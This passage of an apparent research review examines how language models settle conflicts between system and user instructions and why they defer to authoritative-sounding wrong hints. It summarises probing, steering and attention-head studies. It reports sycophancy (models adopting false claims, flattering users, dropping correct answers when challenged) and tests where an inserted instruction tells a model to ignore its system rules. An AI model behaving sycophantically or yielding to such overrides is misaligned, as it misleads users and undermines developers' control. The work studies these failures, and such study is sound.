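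The comparison keeps the two demands in the same order, but it changes how far apart they are and puts role markers between them. Either change could weaken the first demand, so a negative delta doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned to discount developers.

### Shortcuts for telling roles apart

Training on the hierarchy rewards the right reply, however the model arrives at it. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained this way learn to distinguish the roles at all. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on those of Wallace and colleagues, then gave it system prompts with rules on when to refuse, such as one for a financial bot that must not recommend investments. They added an instruction to each conversation to ignore these rules. The model should disregard this instruction if it is in the user's message, but has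 much more reason to follow it if it is in the system prompt, because it then comes from the developer.

The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 per cent when it was in the system prompt. The original model refused 100 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system prompt. Fine-tuning therefore made the model less sensitive to role, perhaps because it learned to refuse a certain kind of sentence.

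Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text looked like an instruction but the model had to treat it as data. The model improved, but when they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its output hardly changed. It had learned to recognise the kinds of task that usually appear in system prompts. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but the model was also giving priority to whatever came first. When they put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", ahead of the main instruction, its success against one attack fell from 100 per cent to below 50. Changing only the numbers that tell the model each token's position, so that the instruction seemed further from the start, also lowered its success. Fine-tuning with a large gap between the position numbers of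 the system prompt and the user's message made the model rely less on both shortcuts.

These results matter for any search inside a model because a signal that distinguishes the system prompt from the user's message may reflect only which text comes first or which looks more like a typical system instruction.

### Predicting the winner

*How Language Models Choose Sides* examines activations in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen because it followed the system prompt least. The paper records them at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, and uses them to predict whether the model will follow the system prompt or the user. Difference-in-means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, and a logistic regression probe reached 0.92. A mass-mean probe, which is a difference-in-means direction corrected for how the activations vary within each class, did best at 0.97.

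The probe's accuracy of 0.97 should be compared with 0.80, the accuracy of a classifier the researchers trained without activations. That classifier used only the pair of demands, the phrasing of each instruction, and which demand was in the system prompt. The activations therefore add 17 points of accuracy. This baseline is needed because Llama follows the system prompt much more often for some pairs than for others, and activations at the end of a prompt probably carry information about which demands it contains. A probe could identify the pair and predict which side usually wins without detecting any decision between the two. Accuracy fell to about 0.50 with shuffled labels, but that result doesn't rule out this possibility.

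Even this margin may be too large, because the classifier adds up the effect of each fact separately. If the system prompt usually wins when it asks for prose and loses when it asks for JSON, but other pairs show the opposite pattern, the classifier can't learn the difference. The biases that Geng and colleagues found would produce such differences. A similar experiment suggests how well a better baseline might predict the winner. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) gave models two files of instructions for the same job, such as two house styles for describing a change to a program. In most replies, the models followed one file and dropped the rules found only in the other. For three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, predicting the usual winner for each pair of files in each order was right for 96 to 99 per cent of these replies.

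*Choose Sides* reports two checks on other models that raise the same doubt. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes also did well when trained and tested at the end of the system prompt. The model has not read the user's demand at that point, so the probes must be using what the system prompt asks for or how it is phrased, rather than a choice between the two instructions. Probes trained on one category of demand and tested on others had an average accuracy of 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within the same category. A general code for "the system prompt will win" should transfer better.

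The three methods also found different directions. In Llama, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.022 between the difference-in-means and mass-mean directions, 0.069 between difference-in-means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between mass-mean and logistic regression.

### Steering towards the system prompt

To test whether such directions affect which instruction the model follows, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the pairs: JSON versus plain text, bulleted versus numbered lists, past versus present tense, and opening with "Hello" versus "Greetings". They trained one logistic regression probe for each pair at layer 12 and averaged the four directions. They also excluded broken text from their measure of "genuine" compliance, which was necessary because 98.3 per cent of the replies at one setting were repetitive loops.

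| Direction added | Strength | Genuine compliance with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| One probe for a single pair | 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes | 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes | 7 | 0.530 |

At strength 5, the fairest comparison, the average direction did clearly better than any single probe. The mass-mean direction, which separated the two outcomes best, reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

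Each pair gives two cases, depending on which demand is in the system prompt. At strength 7, compliance exceeded 0.65 in six of the eight cases and stayed at the floor in two. The system prompt asked for JSON in one of those two and, judging by the researchers' examples, for the past tense in the other. The reverse cases reached 0.85 for plain text and 0.95 for the present tense. We would expect this pattern if the direction pushed the model towards plain text and away from the past tense, whether the system prompt or the user asked for them. The score of 0.95 may also be too high, because the program that checked tense counted any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense, including a steered reply written in the future tense.

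The other two pairs are better evidence for an effect of role, since the system prompt won more often whichever demand it made. But the researchers trained the probes on the same four pairs they steered, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction works on a new conflict. They also didn't include a random direction in the comparison. The causal evidence comes from one model and four conflicts over format and wording, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to conflicts over meaning or safety.

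### Other ways to change the winner

*Who is In Charge?* describes an earlier attempt on the same Llama model. Because the model usually obeyed a demand attributed to a majority of professionals, the author computed a difference-in-means direction from conflicts between system and user to conflicts between a majority and a minority. Adding this direction was meant to give the system prompt some of the majority's influence. But the two sets of prompts differ in layout as well as how often the preferred side wins, so the direction reflects more than the majority's influence.

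In one test, the system prompt required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. Under strong steering, the model used it 20 times, as the system prompt required. When the instructions were swapped, the model used it 339 times, mostly by repeating one phrase, although the system prompt now called for fewer than two. The author concluded from results like these that the direction strengthens instruction-following in general. But the evidence is a few case studies, steering with a random vector sometimes had similar effects, and the 339 uses could also be a sign that the model was breaking down. The study's probes are more informative. The direction for conflicts between system and user was nearly perpendicular to those for conflicts between people of different standing, which suggests that the model may represent the authority of a channel and the authority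 of a person differently.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changed the winner much more reliably without looking for a direction. An attention head gives each earlier token t a weight aₜ and a value vector vₜ, which holds the information it can fetch from that token. Its output is the weighted sum of these values. Their method, V-Steer, multiplies each value by a factor mₜ:

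output = Σ aₜ mₜ vₜ

By default, m is 3.5 for tokens in the system prompt's demand, 0.25 for tokens in the user's demand, and 1 for all other tokens. V-Steer applies the change only in heads where the user's demand contributes more than the system prompt's demand to the score of the model's most likely next token.

On the test set from *Control Illusion*, obedience to the system prompt rose from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In one condition it rose from 4.9 to 92.0 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than most in this research. The drop in MMLU score depends on the settings. A cruder version that changes whole messages lowered the smaller model's score from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent. When the user's message was suppressed less, the score fell only to 64.2 per cent and obedience still rose to 60.6 per cent.

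V-Steer shows that the balance between two texts in the attention heads affects which one the model follows, but it does not locate a representation of authority. The researchers tell the method which text should win. They also reversed it to favour an intern over a chief executive when the two made opposing demands, which reduced obedience to the chief executive from 42.1 to 14.9 per cent in the smaller Llama. The choice of heads hardly affected obedience, which was 83.9 per cent when they changed every head and 83.5 per cent when they changed only the selected ones, though changing every head made the output repetitive 14 times as often. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the selected heads form a stable circuit for ranking roles.

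### Authority or outcome

The probes in *How Language Models Choose Sides* learned to predict which instruction would win, which is different from which one has authority. In Llama-3.1-8B the system prompt usually loses, so an accurate probe will usually predict that the user's instruction wins. Accuracy was about the same in Qwen2.5-7B, where putting a demand in the system channel weakens it, and in gpt-oss-20b, where doing so strengthens it. This makes sense if the probes detect the coming outcome or the prompt features that determine it.

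Changing which instruction wins doesn't require a representation of authority either. In the experiment by Razmara and colleagues, both files were in the system prompt and had equal rank. For each of the 16 jobs, the researchers used the other 15 to compute a direction, taking the difference in means between prompts in which the first file won and those in which the second won. In three models, steering with this direction flipped 38 to 49 per cent of the outcomes, while random directions of the same size flipped 0 to 3 per cent.

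The four conditions of the *Choose Sides* benchmark already allow a test that would help separate the two explanations. A signal that encodes the standing of the system prompt should be present when the user makes no demand and when the model follows the user over the system prompt. It should not differ between two demands in the same user message. A signal for the outcome should track which demand the model follows in every conflict, including those within one message. Researchers could train a probe to predict whether the model follows the first or second demand in a single message, then apply it unchanged to conflicts between system and user. If the probe still predicted which demand the model followed, and steering with it changed that choice, the signal would encode the outcome. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the existing probes transfer poorly between categories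 of demand.

A search for authority itself would need examples that differ only in role. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detecting malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes, takes this approach. The researchers put the same web documents into system, user, assistant and tool messages and trained probes to identify the role, so a document's topic couldn't reveal the role. The shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found suggest that a document's position in the prompt still could, so a careful version would vary position too.

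Researchers would then have to show that the model uses this role signal to settle conflicts. They could put the demands for English and French in the same user message, shift the activations of one demand towards the system role, and see whether the model follows that demand more often. The effect should be the same whichever language they shift, and it should disappear when there is no conflict. Based on the existing results, the model should follow the shifted demand more often in Gemma-4-31B but less often in Llama-3.1-8B, where the system channel weakens a demand. These opposite effects would be unlikely to arise by accident.

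## Believing a claim because of who makes it

When the metallurgist tells the tutor that the answer is rhenium, not tungsten, the tutor has to choose between two factual claims rather than two instructions. Taking an expert's word is often sensible, so researchers use cases where the expert is wrong and the model would otherwise answer correctly. They keep the claim the same and change who makes it.

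### The same wrong hint from four ranks

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam and required them to reply with a single letter. After the answer options they added a one-line hint that gave a wrong answer, such as "Hint: A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". Other versions attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student or a chief medical resident.

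The physician's hint lowered accuracy to 15 per cent in Llama, 29 per cent in Qwen and 34 per cent in Gemma, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about the starting point. It reports accuracy of roughly 60 per cent without a hint, but also says the test used only questions that each model answered correctly without one, which would make the starting point 100 per cent.

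*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, gives exact figures for each rank. It tested 11 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, law and medicine, with both right and wrong hints. The table shows how many percentage points two of the models gained or lost on the medical licensing questions.

| Source of the hint | Gemma-2-9B, right hint | Gemma-2-9B, wrong hint | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, right hint | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, wrong hint |
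|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −8.3 | +2.4 | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year student | +1.0 | −0.6 | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief resident | +6.7 | −3.8 | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +27.3 | −22.5 | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Most of the change comes at the last step, although both papers describe the effect as graded and the ranks are in the right order. A chief resident is also a doctor, so the models may be reacting to the word "physician" as much as to a position on a scale. In the first row, both models did worse with the right answer from a first-year student than with no hint, as if the student's opinion counted against the answer. The no-hint baseline isn't always a fair comparison, though. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18.1 points higher with a wrong hint from a first-year student than with no hint, which suggests that adding a hint changes more than the evidence about the answer.

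To find where the hint takes effect, Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the correct and hinted letters at every layer. They defined the "peak layer" as the first layer from which the hinted letter stays at least 0.05 ahead of the correct one when the hint comes from the physician. This was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. In Gemma, the two probabilities stayed close to their no-hint values until layer 28, then moved sharply apart. When the hint came from someone of lower rank, the hinted letter never overtook the correct one.

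### Why the average vector fails

If models had a general direction for trusting a source, adding it to the activations should make them more deferential on any question. Joswin and colleagues looked for one at the last token of the prompt, at the peak layer. For each question q they computed

v_q = h_q(physician's hint) − h_q(no hint)

and added v_q to the activation from the prompt without a hint. This switched 63 to 82 per cent of the answers to the hinted letter, among questions that the physician's hint had flipped. They then averaged v_q over all the questions and added the average instead. It switched at most 7 per cent, no better than a random vector.

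Adding the per-question vector v_q to the no-hint activation gives exactly the activation from the physician's prompt, so the experiment is equivalent to activation patching. Its success shows that by the peak layer the last token already carries most of what the model needs to give the hinted answer. Because v_q contains everything that the hint changed, including the choice of letter, the result doesn't show that v_q represents authority.

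The average of v_q across questions does not cause the flips. Suppose that v_q = t + c_q, where t is a boost in trust shared by all questions and c_q is specific to one question. If the c_q point in different directions, averaging removes most of them and leaves t. If t were responsible for the flips, the average would still cause them, so at this layer and position the effect must depend on c_q.

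Work on persuasion suggests what c_q might contain. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a passage arguing for a wrong option. In a Llama 3 model, one attention head in layer 17 had an especially large effect on the answer. Its outputs formed four clusters, one per option, at roughly the corners of a tetrahedron, and successful persuasion moved the output from the correct option's corner to the wrong option's corner. Moving from option A to option B is the opposite of moving from B to A, so the moves between all possible pairs of corners add up to zero. Vectors that switch the answer to one question could therefore cancel out in an average across questions.

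The result is limited evidence against a direction for trust, for two reasons. First, a prompt without a hint contains no source for the model to trust, so even a real trust direction would have nothing to act on. Joswin and colleagues partly addressed this in a second experiment, where they subtracted the first-year student's activation from the physician's and added the difference to prompts that did contain a hint from a lower rank. The per-question differences lowered accuracy towards the level seen with the physician's hint, but the average difference again had almost no effect. Second, the hinted answer is already ahead at the peak layer. A signal about the source's standing could act several layers earlier, or at the tokens of the hint, and have no influence by this layer.

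An average vector can carry information about rank without affecting the answer. In Gemma, the average vector for the physician had a length of 61.2 at the peak layer, compared with 40.6 to 44.7 for the other ranks. Joswin and colleagues interpret this geometry as evidence for a dedicated subspace through which authority affects the output. Their steering results are evidence against this interpretation, at least for the average vectors they tested.

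Other averaged directions have worked. Kumar and Chopra's authority direction shifted answers even on questions it was not fitted to. Mammen and colleagues built a direction from writing style. They collected correct answers to the same questions in the styles of a professor and a high-school student, without saying who was speaking, and took the difference in means. In one pair, the student explains gene editing as "kinda like" find-and-replace in a Word document. When the prompt included a physician's wrong hint, subtracting this direction in the middle third of the network moved accuracy back towards its level without the hint.

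This result may not contradict the null result, because the direction came from different text and acted at different layers. The evidence for it is also weaker, since Mammen and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector and don't say whether the steered models still benefited from a physician's correct hint. The models should still benefit if the aim is to remove blind trust rather than to make them ignore other people.

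### Is the correct answer erased?

Joswin and colleagues claim that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained probes to identify the correct letter from the model's activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the peak layer. Chance accuracy with four options is 0.25. Linear and non-linear probes both failed, from which the researchers conclude that the model had not merely rearranged the information.

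The probe scored far below chance, which means that the hinted letter was now represented in the part of the activation where the probe had been trained to read the correct one. If the probe had found no information about the answer, it would have been right about a quarter of the time.

This result was almost inevitable. When a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so a probe trained on such cases can score well by detecting the upcoming output. On a flipped question, the model is by definition about to give the hinted letter, so a probe that detects the output will be wrong nearly every time. A non-linear probe has the same problem, because the ambiguity is in the training examples. A better test would train new probes on the prompts with hints, still using the correct letter as the label. If those also failed, the correct answer would be hard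 to recover at that layer and position, though it might be recoverable elsewhere, such as at the answer-option tokens.

The persuasion experiments suggest that information about the correct answer survives in the option tokens. Sun and colleagues trained probes on these tokens, just before the influential heads read them, and could tell correct options from the ones the passage promoted. This alone is weak evidence, since a probe might detect only which option the passage had mentioned. But they also trained a very small correction to how those heads read the tokens, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On new questions with a persuasive passage, this raised accuracy by 12.3 to 41.3 percentage points across four models, while similar corrections to random heads in the same layers had negligible effects. A correction that small could hardly have supplied the answers to questions it wasn't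 trained on, so the information must still have been in the model.

The written reasoning that Joswin and colleagues collected supports the same conclusion in at least one case. When asked about the urine of a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma correctly worked out that pH and bicarbonate would be low and ammonium high, both with and without the hint. But with the hint, it then chose the physician's option, which lists bicarbonate as high. In other cases, the hint seems to have distorted the reasoning itself. Qwen normally recognised a newborn's caramel-like smell as a sign of maple syrup urine disease, but with the hint it attributed the smell to phenylketonuria, which fit the physician's answer.

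### When claimed expertise makes no difference

An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about authority. The researchers put a wrong opinion before each question in the MMLU test and measured how often seven models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with it. When the opinion was simply "I believe the right answer is B", the models agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The researchers report that having the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert in some subject changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. They conclude that models do not represent the user's expertise at all.

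The detailed results are more complicated, especially when the opinion belongs to a third person ("A researcher in quantum computing ... they believe") rather than the user. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the wrong opinion.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
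| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

When users described their own expertise, only Pythia agreed clearly more with users who claimed advanced expertise. The difference was about 7 points, which exceeds the stated maximum of 4.4. When the opinion came from a third person, all four instruction-tuned models agreed more with the advanced source, by 5.9 to 11.4 points, but the other three models did not show this pattern.

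This bears on how to reconcile the two studies. Joswin and colleagues stress that they placed the hint after the question, whereas Wang and colleagues placed the opinion before it. Order cannot be the whole explanation, because the third-person prompts also put the opinion first and still show an effect of expertise. Joswin and colleagues offer three other reasons:

- their sources held recognised medical positions, while the earlier prompts described competence in phrases like "able to work independently on common tasks";
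- the earlier prompts, they say, paired experts with questions from unrelated fields;
- a user can claim any expertise, whereas their hints reported someone else's.

The table best supports the last reason, since the third-person prompts used the same descriptions and the same way of choosing subjects. That reason also fits Kumar and Chopra's tests, in which verified sources had a stronger effect than self-described experts. The other reasons, as well as order, may help explain why the physician's effect was so much larger, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

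Wang and colleagues base their claim that models do not encode a user's expertise on activations from layer 32 of Llama. They reduced these to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The three levels of expertise overlapped, while prompts with a bare opinion formed a separate cluster. But describing the user adds a sentence to the prompt, which could easily account for most of the variation and hide a smaller difference between levels. Training a probe to tell beginners from advanced users would be a more direct test. Layer 32 is also the model's last layer, where the activation mostly reflects the answer it is about to give. For the same reason, their patching experiment at this layer, which could both induce and suppress agreement, reveals little about how the model arrives at its answer.

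### An opinion registered before the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the user's opinion from the choice of answer. It compares three prompts, using science and medicine questions from MMLU. Suppose the correct answer is (D), helium. The plain prompt contains only the question and the options, and the model answers D. The deceptive prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model switches to B. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the two letters, so helium is now B. The answer changes from D to B in both cases, but only the deceptive prompt makes it wrong. Whatever appears in the deceptive run but not in the label-swapped one should therefore concern the opinion.

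The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (d_patched − d_target) / (d_plain − d_target)

Here d is the original letter's score minus the new letter's, and the target is the run that receives the copy. If D scores 4 above B in the plain run, 2 below it in the deceptive run and 1 above it after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

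In Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on, so the model retrieves its answer in those later layers. Copying activations into the deceptive run began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token by then, although the logit lens showed no preference for any answer until several layers later.

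Joswin and colleagues found that the hinted answer overtakes the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues found that these two models start retrieving an answer at the same layers even when nobody has offered an opinion. The peak layer therefore seems to be where these models settle on any answer. An opinion that arrives earlier can redirect the retrieval, so the model need not delete an answer it had already chosen.

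Patching single attention heads in the same way revealed two groups. From layer 17, the heads that mattered in the deceptive run were largely the same ones that mattered in the label-swapped run (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably retrieve answers in general. Before layer 17, a few heads mattered only when the user gave an opinion. Probes could read the user's suggested answer from the output of these "opinion heads", but could read the correct answer only weakly.

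Patching four opinion heads in Llama reduced agreement with the wrong opinion from 100 to 13.5 per cent, on questions chosen because the opinion had changed the answer. The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where patching ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6 per cent in Mistral-7B and 23.0 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Ablation is a harsher test because it removes everything a head does. Removing one head in Llama raised accuracy in the deceptive run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered plain accuracy by at most 6. In the other two models, the largest gain was 16 to 18 points, and plain accuracy fell by about 5 at most. These figures show that the heads are not essential for answering questions, but they do not show whether a model without them would still accept a correct opinion.

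The result transfers well across wordings. Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were also among the top ten in each of three other tests:

- free-form trivia questions, which have no option letters;
- conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer and proposes another;
- opinions that only describe the answer, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

The opinion heads may carry something like a pointer to the option the user prefers, which later layers use to find that option in the current prompt. The third test makes it unlikely that the heads just copy a word from the prompt, and they don't seem to carry the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied an opinion head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the first question's suggested answer only about a fifth as much as an answer retrieval head's output did.

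This mechanism is at least partly present before a model is trained as an assistant, and the training strengthens it. Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B were also among the ten strongest in the base version, the model before that training. The assistant version's ten strongest heads had effects more than twice as large as the same heads had in the base version. The answer retrieval heads hardly changed.

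None of these prompts varied the speaker's standing, so the opinion heads show where the model processes what someone said, but not where it processes how much to trust them. Researchers could test this directly with the hints from four medical ranks, by copying the opinion heads' outputs from a physician's prompt into a first-year student's prompt with the same wrong letter. If the model then followed the student, the heads would carry the source's rank along with the opinion. If nothing changed, rank would have to take effect through other heads or at other positions.

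### "Are you sure?"

The metallurgist stops proposing rhenium and just asks whether the tutor is sure. The model can't rely on a pointer to the user's preferred answer here, because the user hasn't named one. Chen and colleagues tested this with the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten most influential early heads were also in the top ten when the user stated an opinion, and the correlation between the two cases across early heads was just 0.27. Mistral also used a largely different set of heads. Gemma gave way in only 0.8 per cent of cases, which left 12 usable examples, too few to analyse.

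Several of the heads specific to this challenge strongly encoded the original correct answer after the user expressed doubt. Patching in their earlier outputs helped restore that answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer, which is plausible, though a probe can show only that a head encodes an answer, not that it suppresses it. The encoding is also further evidence that deference does not generally work by erasing the correct answer, since the model still represents that answer while switching away from it.

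Earlier work had linked such challenges to a limited number of heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) picked out the 64 heads with the largest effects, examined how strongly they attended to the user's challenge, and tested their role by ablating them. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared heads with other parts of the network in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and challenged each answer. They trained probes to detect when the model dropped a correct answer, then steered against the directions the probes found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after the challenge.

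| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction in perceptrons | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In Gemma, the residual-stream probe was 99.6 per cent accurate at its best layer, yet steering with residual-stream directions did nothing useful. Steering a selected group of heads worked better in both models. In Llama, however, steering in a random direction produced 9 points of change, about a third of the improvement. The effect carried over only modestly to other tests. Gemma's rate of caving fell from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on MMLU but only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. In Llama, the system prompt did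 as well on MMLU as steering did.

The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended particularly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology. But a model can apologise without giving up its answer. When asked whether the Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the steered Gemma still told the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologised, then repeated its correct answer, humans.

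Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with an existing one for truthfulness. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same, but the two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 within heads. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate, but the model still dropped correct answers about as often.

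## Whether agreement with users is one representation or several

In Llama, the heads that carry a user's stated opinion largely differ from those that respond to "Are you sure?", so sycophancy may involve several mechanisms. The metallurgist could get the tutor to agree that the answer is rhenium, which is false, that it is tungsten, which is true, or that chemistry is more beautiful than physics, which is a matter of opinion. The tutor could also call her question brilliant without agreeing to anything. If one internal state produced all four replies, suppressing it to stop the tutor from accepting "rhenium" would also make the tutor less likely to accept "tungsten".

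### The transfer test

To test whether two kinds of agreement share a representation, researchers learn a direction from one kind and apply it unchanged to the other. If a probe trained on agreement with false facts also recognises agreement with opinions, or a steering vector learned from false facts also changes how often the model adopts opinions, that suggests a shared representation. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, model the test on double dissociation, which requires showing that each of two processes can fail while the other stays intact. They call it cognitive science's gold standard for showing that processes are distinct.

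Whether a probe transfers between datasets is not conclusive evidence either way. It may transfer only because the replies in both datasets contain "You're right", or fail to transfer only because the datasets differ in topic or format.

### False agreement, true agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. The first is sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's mistaken belief, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. The second is genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a correct belief, such as that 18 − 12 is 6. The third is praise for the user, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers presented the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling the user brilliant for such a sum would always be excessive.

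They used nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. For each behaviour, they took the difference in mean activations between examples with and without it, measured at the end of the model's reply. They did this in five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

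In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2. The other four models showed the same pattern.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. But the same geometry would arise if the model represented only whether the reply agrees with the user and whether it is true. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and the second is 1 for a true reply and −1 for a false one. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1) and genuine agreement is (1, 1), which are perpendicular. In early layers, where the model does not yet represent whether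 the reply is true, the second number is missing and the two are identical. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

They then steered three of the models. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over layers. A layer counts as selective if steering it changed the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as either of the other two behaviours.

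| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
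| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The experiment's design almost guarantees that these figures look highly selective between the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the models agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If the models had a single representation for all agreement, steering it up would also have raised only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum. Steering it down would have lowered only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

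A test on harder questions from TruthfulQA avoids this problem. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its replies and with a correct claim in 6.2 per cent. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and agreement with correct claims by 0.2. Steering towards genuine agreement raised correct agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. This small but real double dissociation counts against a single control for agreement. It does not rule out the combination of agreement and truth, because pushing towards agreement and pushing away from truth both favour the user's answer when the user is wrong, but oppose each other when the user is right.

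In a test with several turns of pressure, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. The number of times it changed sides rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

The separation of praise from agreement is easier to accept, because the two directions were nearly perpendicular at every depth in all five models. The researchers also included phrases like "perfectly adequate" and "not exceptional", so that the praise direction would not simply detect flattering words. However, they measured praise by having the model complete the words "you are", so the steering results compare praise and agreement in different kinds of output.

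### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues divided sycophantic agreement further, into agreement with false facts and agreement with opinions. For each conversation, GPT-5-mini wrote a first exchange in which the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position. The researchers then added a user pushback, picked at random from ten stock phrases. The model under study, Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the final reply, and GPT-5 labeled whether it switched to agreeing with the user. A human checker agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels.

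The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of these conversations. The table gives their AUROC.

| Training examples | Test examples | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

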